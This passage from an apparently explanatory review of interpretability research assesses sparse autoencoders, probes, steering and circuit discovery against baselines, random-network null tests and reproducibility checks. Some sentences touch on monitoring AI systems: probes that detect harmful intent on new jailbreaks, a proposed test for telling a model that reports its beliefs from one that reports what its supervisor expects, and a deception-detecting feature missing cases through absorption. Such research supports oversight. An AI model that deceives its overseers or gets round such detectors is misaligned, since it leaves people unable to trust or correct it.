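On the larger Gemma model, SAEs originally scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers, while LoRA scored about 0.6. Using labels from several of the forums, Jørgensen and Hansen raised SAEs to roughly LoRA's level, but prompting was still better.

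Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of features and labels. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, and the filter for features likely to steer well helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a steering strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept too. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so better-worded labels can't explain all of the improvement.

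This makes the new result less of a reversal than it first appears. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts and measured how well SAEs could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for those that matched a tag unusually well. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the features selected this way.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair either, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper instead of running it on the new concepts. They did rerun prompting, and its score went up, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than the old labels. LoRA and difference in means might have improved for the same reason. The new procedure also needs labelled text, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they can find concepts nobody thought to label.

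Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and the gains held on a second layer and four more forums. But they failed to get good steering from the SAEs for another model, Llama 3.1. AxBench probably understated how well the best SAE features can steer, though prompting still performs best.

### Probes on scarce, noisy and unfamiliar data

SAEs might have an advantage when training data are poor. If a few SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to those features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page.

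For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. With so many methods and settings, anyone who reports only the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, they picked whichever method did best on one set of data, tested it on another, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result.

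With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and ended up slightly worse off on average. Adding SAE probes didn't help when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When they mislabeled some training examples or tested on unfamiliar kinds of text, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, and logistic regression did better on average.

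The results also depended on how much work went into the baseline. An SAE probe that used only the last token of a text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as an earlier Anthropic study had done with better results, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole text. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared after they worked hard on a baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

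SAEs were more useful for finding mistakes in a dataset. One SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text did not match many labels in a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also reveal problems with the labels, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

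Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about a safety task in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. SAE probes did worse, although the team had expected them to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

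### Whether these were fair tests of SAEs

Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), objected that DeepMind's probing experiments didn't test the main hopes for SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true but had never seen a strong argument for it.

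According to Marks, a fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and decide which features the probe may use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers started with a classifier that was supposed to recognise people's professions from short biographies but had also learned to rely on gender. They found the gender-related features and switched them off. This required no labelled data separating gender from profession, which ordinary retraining would have needed.

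Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test with an AI model in place of the person. On three tasks where SAE probes performed poorly on unfamiliar text, they had the model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant. This improved the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These gains were much smaller than the losses from unfamiliar text.

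One of the tasks shows why choosing features by their descriptions may not be enough. The probe had to recognise mentions of a living room, and one feature scored 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature responded to the English phrase but not the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this, so a careful person would have kept it.

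Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Other practical applications had failed, the known flaws in SAEs were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived. He also thought that a slightly worse probe would have been acceptable, but that a much worse one suggested the SAE had failed to find the relevant concept, or that harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model.

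The experiments are good evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers, and Marks doesn't dispute that. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs help people discover things. But the living-room feature is a problem for discovery too, because someone who trusted its description would misunderstand what the SAE had found.

### Locating circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is closer to what interpretability researchers say they want to do. It has two kinds of test, covering four tasks and five models. In one, a method has to find the parts of a network that matter most for a task, and the connections between them. In the other, it has to find where the network stores a particular variable.

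Suppose a model answers "(4 + 1) × 2" with 10, and a researcher thinks one direction in its activations holds the sum, 5. The researcher runs the model on "(3 + 4) × 6", copies the value along that direction, and inserts it into the first calculation. If the direction holds the sum, the model should answer 14, because it is multiplying 7 by 2. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions for which such swaps most often give the expected answer.

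DAS did best at finding variables, and SAE features did no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, while an SAE only learns to reconstruct activations. DAS also requires the researcher to name the variable in advance. The tie with neurons is a more serious problem for SAEs, because they became popular as a better alternative to neurons. Mueller and colleagues still say the results make them more confident that the field has made real progress, since the benchmark can distinguish between methods.

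MIB has a public leaderboard, and a 2025 competition used it to compare new entries. This is much like the process Furman described in mainstream AI, where people try many modifications and keep the ones that score well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped in finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For finding variables, methods that could learn curved relationships as well as straight directions did substantially better. But this flexibility could also help a method find variables that the network doesn't really use, which tests on random networks could check.

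### Whether better reconstruction was progress

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers mostly judged new SAE designs by how accurately they could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* illustrates the weakness of this standard with the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary that has a separate feature for every possible input. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time.

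Real SAEs can have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose that text about pigs produces the activation m + p, where m and p are perpendicular directions of length one, m for "mammal" and p for whatever is specific to pigs. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs 1 of each, for a total of 2. If its pig feature instead points along m + p, it needs only √2, about 1.41, of that feature. Both arrangements reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The SAE therefore ends up with a "mammal" feature that is active for dogs and horses but not for pigs.

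SAEBench scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, including absorption. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns broad and narrow features together by building them in levels. It was worse at reconstruction than two of its main rivals but came first on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction for every design but made absorption worse, except in Matryoshka SAEs, which mostly avoided this problem. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would therefore have picked the wrong one for several purposes.

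Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAEs had improved over time, using eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer SAEs made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity had clearly improved over the same period, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that this measure may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Greater sparsity didn't reliably help either. Less sparse SAEs made better probes, and in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, sparsity made little difference to steering.

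Some of the newer designs improved on the original SAE in ways that matter, though. They showed less absorption and were better at changing one fact without disturbing related ones, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

These findings are only as good as the metrics, and a 2026 audit found serious problems with some of them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the measures in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to create. Two of them failed badly:

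- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that relies on gender to identify doctors. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features most closely associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, damages the probe for that category and leaves the others alone.

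Chanin ran the same tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features switched off, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have had to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP scores both fell as an SAE trained, which would suggest that training made it worse.

Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and compared these with a perfect SAE built from the true features. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR, even at the metric's standard setting. This particularly weakens the claims about Matryoshka SAEs, which came first on five metrics, including SCR and TPP.

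The audit found probing tests more reliable. The most reliable one used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five datasets, but even it had trouble distinguishing SAEs of similar design. When Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, a different version scored best each time on several of the other metrics. SAEs may therefore have improved in ways that the tests were too noisy to detect.

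Reconstruction error was far steadier than any of the other measures, so even a small improvement showed up clearly. This probably helps explain why researchers relied on it so heavily. Reducing it had some value, because an SAE can't help with information that it loses. But researchers had much better evidence that their SAEs were improving at reconstruction than that this helped with anything else.

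### How far selection has worked

In the comparisons so far, sometimes the newer method wins, sometimes a simple baseline beats it, and sometimes the ranking depends on the task.

| Newer method | Alternative | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Neurons | Being easy to describe, in Bricken and colleagues' ratings | Newer method wins |
| SAE features | Single entries in the raw activations | Detecting a concept from very few numbers, in SAEBench | Newer method wins |
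| SAE features | Neurons | Finding a variable, in MIB | No improvement |
| SAE steering | Prompting | Steering, in AxBench and the reply to it | Simple baseline wins |
| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | 113 classification tasks, and detecting harmful intent | Simple baseline wins |
| Later SAE designs | Original SAE | The metrics in SAEBench | Depends on the task |

SAEs produce units that people can describe more easily than older units, which is what SAEs were designed to do. They mostly lost to other methods on practical tasks that those methods could already do. If researchers had chosen methods by their performance on such tasks, SAEs would not have become dominant in 2024.

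Tests against older methods did eventually help redirect research. AxBench, the probing study and DeepMind's results all appeared between January and March 2025, and one of the field's leading teams changed direction at the end of that period. But this was more than a year after SAEs became popular, and the tests could have been run earlier, since probes, prompting and fine-tuning were all available in 2023. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the newest of the leading methods, arrived after AxBench, SAEBench and MIB, but the main evidence that they outperform SAEs still comes from an auditing game run by their developers.

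The tests are also not fully independent, because some of them share authors. Nanda is an author of SAEBench, the probing study and DeepMind's post. Atticus Geiger is an author of both AxBench and MIB, and he helped invent DAS, which came first in one of MIB's two tests. These connections don't make the results wrong, and the probing researchers reached a conclusion they had hoped not to reach. But the rankings would be more convincing if people with no stake in any of the methods reproduced them.

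Marks also argues that a probe isn't really an interpretability method if someone uses it only as a classifier and never looks at what it has learned. When such a probe beats an SAE, the result shows that the task didn't require understanding the model, which should lower expectations for interpretability in general, not only for SAEs. On this view, the return to probes in 2025 was a sensible choice of tool, but it didn't replace a worse explanation with a better one.

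Winning a benchmark doesn't establish understanding either. Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the direction that way. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" to the model. Predicting behaviour isn't enough, because anyone who wants to know what a network will do can run it, as another commenter told Furman.

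A better test would use a problem that people can't solve with more data or a cleverer prompt. Marks suggests distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it expects its human supervisor to believe. Both models give the same answer whenever the supervisor can check it, so ordinary examples can't distinguish them. Removing gender from the profession classifier was a small-scale version of this problem, but Marks acknowledges that a simple word-deletion method also works well there. SAEBench turned that experiment into a standard metric, SCR, one of the two metrics Chanin now advises researchers not to use.

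## Tests of whether the methods find real structure

A convincing explanation of a network may come from patterns in its input text or from the interpretability method itself. Researchers can check for this by running the method where there is nothing to find, or by running it twice and comparing the results.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests many points, so some will look active by chance. If each of 10,000 points has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will look active.

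*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent check for neural networks. Researchers give the network random weights, which removes everything it learned, and run the same analysis again. If they repeat this with B random networks, the chance of seeing such a strong result without any learning is estimated by

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

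With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on random networks.

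Some findings hold up under this test, but in a weaker form. Researchers had reported that language models represent where places are, because a probe can estimate latitude and longitude from a place name's activations. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before any processing) already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers do contribute, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

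### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens activated it.

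In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, but by 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped. The small-model result fits a 2023 comparison by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished their one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received fresh random noise every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The score therefore detects a consistent relationship between the text and the activations, but this relationship doesn't have to come from training.

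One possible reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features in untrained networks is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to recover. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE can therefore find them even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in small simulations but did not settle the cause.

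Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who defends SAEs, suspected that poor automated labels explained the result. That may be only partly right. Many of the labels could be accurate, because random networks have plenty of features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the networks by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but stayed narrow in random ones. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers, which they cite, also found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

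Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen at random values. Classifiers given five features scored only 3% to 8% worse with the frozen versions. A version that allowed small adjustments to the decoder's directions preserved the network's predictions about as well as full training, and sometimes better. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the network's own directions.

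### When several explanations fit

Comparing a network with a random one can show that the first network learned something, but not which explanation of it is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why the evidence may not settle which one is right.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "underspecification" for cases where the data contain too little information to decide between interpretations. Its example is a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "male". More data of the same kind won't settle which, but a sentence about a male nurse might.

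The network may also contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, which the paper calls overdetermination. In its small example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. To test a possible circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The table shows the results of this test and of forcing one component to 1.

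| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. Forcing the components to 1 settles the question, because only the circuit with both components gets every case right. This test was easy because the network has two components and the researchers built it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal a backup pathway.

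### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, which gave about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

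They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. This result is more worrying because the test swapped internal values between inputs, which is one of the strictest checks in common use.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some hope for models that use the same neurons for many tasks.

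These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as separate explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves little evidence for choosing between interpretations. Even so, someone who finds one circuit that works in a large model now needs evidence to claim that it is the only one.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in real language models, with more encouraging results. They used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears once, and the model must produce D when it sees "A B C" again. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of five sets of tokens in five Pythia models, they ran an automated method three times to remove connections that made little difference to the output.

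The 75 resulting circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher could easily have mistaken these differences for evidence that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens, and the models continued to work.

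The details of a circuit therefore seem much less reliable than the computation it performs. Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides this problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections the method selected. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Whether features recur across training runs

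SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two pointed in sufficiently similar directions. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M.

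Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. After nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart responded to fragments inside longer words. Treating a single SAE as a list of the model's concepts therefore misses many that another run would have found.

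In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (June 2026) found that features reappeared across runs more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in no more than 5%. The rates are higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test for a match was less strict.

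The unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. They were rarely active, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, and removing them still did much less damage. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammar. The smaller damage is only partly reassuring for safety work, which often looks for rare things.

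The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in different runs, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features to show how this could happen. Eighty had their own directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, just as a map could use north and east or northeast and northwest, and an SAE learns a different set in each run.

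In GPT-2, the shared region had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which is harder to explain by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Some of the instability came from changes that researchers had adopted to improve reconstruction. The original kind of SAE, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, had almost no unstable features in these tests, and 81% of its features were stable. The popular TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for the original at similar sparsity, but only 52% of its features were stable.

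Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones, which automated description scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared, though many still had high-scoring descriptions.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature can recur in every run and still mislead, because the training objective may cause the same mistake each time. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines two ways SAEs split concepts that people would expect to stay whole.

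In feature splitting, one concept becomes several narrower features. An SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Neither feature is wrong, and for some purposes two are more useful than one. But larger SAEs tend to split concepts further, so the number of features counted in a model depends partly on the SAE's size. It also depends on the threshold researchers use to count a split. *Tree SAE* (2026), like Chanin and colleagues, counts one when an extra feature raises a classifier's score by more than 0.03.

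Absorption, which in the earlier example kept a "mammal" feature from responding to pigs, is worse because it makes a feature that otherwise looks reliable miss some cases. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. That feature's direction contained only a small part of the "starts with S" direction, but it was active about five times as strongly as the main feature would have been, so it supplied roughly the same information. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part of its direction, the feature no longer had much effect on whether the model could identify the word's first letter.

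Chanin and colleagues used four artificial features to confirm that the sparsity penalty causes absorption. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. These data met the usual assumptions behind SAEs, so the failure came from the method. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Someone using an affected feature to detect deception could miss the cases that another feature had absorbed.

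### Systems with known answers

Artificial features are useful because researchers know what an SAE ought to find. The microprocessor study that Furman cites as a warning also tested methods on a system that was already understood, in this case a real one. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Neuroscientists often study a brain region by seeing what an animal can't do without it, so Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games.

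The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that many programs use, and a game can depend on one of them for incidental reasons. It would therefore be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because that game fails without it. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed but revealed little about how the chip works. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they remove a component, see a behaviour disappear, and name the component after the behaviour.

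A chip differs from a neural network in many ways, so researchers have also built neural networks whose internal structure is known. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, including Garriga-Alonso, published a collection of these, InterpBench, in 2024. They assign each step of a simple algorithm to a part of a small transformer. During training, they swap a component's activations between two inputs and reward the network if its output changes as the algorithm's would under the matching swap. They also penalise the network if components without an assigned step affect the output. Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method on whether it finds the components that were assigned steps.

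Furman worried that such networks might not resemble normal ones. InterpBench gives a specific reason for concern, because its training discourages the backup pathways that make real circuits hard to identify. Failure on these networks is strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on an ordinary model.

Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue indicating which one applied. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. They didn't dictate where the network should carry out each rule. After training, they removed components directly and confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. Their circuit analysis then detected the difference. This makes their result on rare and common words more convincing,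 because the same analysis can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

### Scoring methods against scientific standards

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Attention methods map which words a model attends to most. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, then base their answers on them.

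| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. The standards are sensible, but Lee and colleagues don't give a procedure for scoring them, and some of the ratings are hard to defend. Falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. Lee and colleagues cite earlier criticism that attention maps often build intuition without making a testable claim. But if someone uses a map to claim that a model relied on certain words, researchers can test that claim by changing the words and seeing whether the output changes.

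Rating SAEs as not reproducible is too simple, because about half the features in the GPT-2 results reappeared almost every time. Lee and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that SAE features depend on the training data, but that study kept the data the same and changed only the random initialization.

The larger problem is that a method can be reproducible and still wrong. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility, but the sentiment probes did about as well on random networks as on BERT. Adding a fourth column for comparison with a suitable null would be more useful than grading the other three more finely.

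### Whether findings transfer between models

Even a correct finding about one model saves little work if researchers have to start again with the next. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that features would recur across enough models for researchers to compile something like a periodic table of them. If they didn't, the field might have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

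Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Components in two models might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar region of weight or activation space. A finding can transfer in one of these respects but not in another.

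Trott tested two of them on a simple kind of attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention. These heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The study covered nine training runs for each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and slightly earlier in larger models. Their location was much less predictable. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

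The timing was very similar across runs, with an average correlation of 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem, because any two curves that start low and then rise will be strongly correlated. All the models also came from one family with the same training data, and Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test whether the models depended on them. Even in this case, which is about the easiest for transfer, a researcher could not use a map of one model to know where to look in another.

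Findings can also fail to transfer between kinds of text. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found using chat data. The finding didn't transfer when the same model read ordinary web pages.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools could analyse every new model from scratch. This would make starting again less work, but researchers would still need to know which differences between models are real. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits show how easily an automated tool can produce different-looking circuits for the same computation.

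### How much of this can be fixed

Researchers can reduce some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE had more stable features than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Makou and colleagues suggest running circuit discovery several times and keeping only the connections found in most runs. Both methods take more compute, and neither corrects errors common to every run. Longer training alone isn't enough, since the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8%.

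Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

This works well when the explanations agree about everything that matters for the purpose, but the circuits in the two-component example don't. Someone who believed that only A mattered would expect switching it off to stop the behaviour, but B would keep it going. If the behaviour were dangerous, this mistake would matter even though the explanation had matched the network on every ordinary input.

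Finding these faults is also progress. The dead salmon study helped push neuroscientists towards better statistics. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can create as many random networks as they like. The tests have also carried over from one method to the next. Researchers tested saliency maps on networks with random weights in 2018 and probes on random representations around the same time. Heap and colleagues later applied the same idea to SAEs.

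That is real accumulation, but the tests have often come late. Evidence that description scores could fail on large random networks appeared in January 2025, well after SAEs had become the leading method. The computing required may explain part of the delay, since each random network in Heap and colleagues' study needed its own SAEs, while running a probe on a random network takes little computing.

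## The return to individual neurons in 2026

In 2026, researchers at three organisations returned to studying individual neurons, which most of the field had stopped using as its basic unit of analysis after 2022. Their results cast doubt on both the reason for that change and the methods that followed. If most neurons were readable all along, much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) addressed a minor problem.

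### The original case against neurons

Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts, which showed that one neuron could respond to things with no obvious connection. They also found a car feature that spread into dog neurons in the next layer, which suggested why this happens. The network seemed to save space by storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later layers could pick it out again. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now says it was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw. They could also make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

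Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

Older evidence also came from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of its neurons looked about as coherent as those for a single neuron, which would mean single neurons have no special status. But in 2017, David Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons in one AlexNet layer with rotated mixtures of them, and far fewer of the new units matched recognisable concepts. The later result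 probably deserves more weight, because Bau's group counted matches against labelled images, while Szegedy's mostly judged images by eye.

A network can be full of polysemantic neurons without having superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. The simplest is that the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. The network might also represent features in some nonlinear way, or build up representations from parts without having separate features at all. An SAE with many more directions than neurons is a sensible remedy for superposition, but not obviously for the other three causes.

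### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata blames the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 on problems with its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools for examining those layers. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

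Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test because, under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one. In his smaller networks, neurons instead covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

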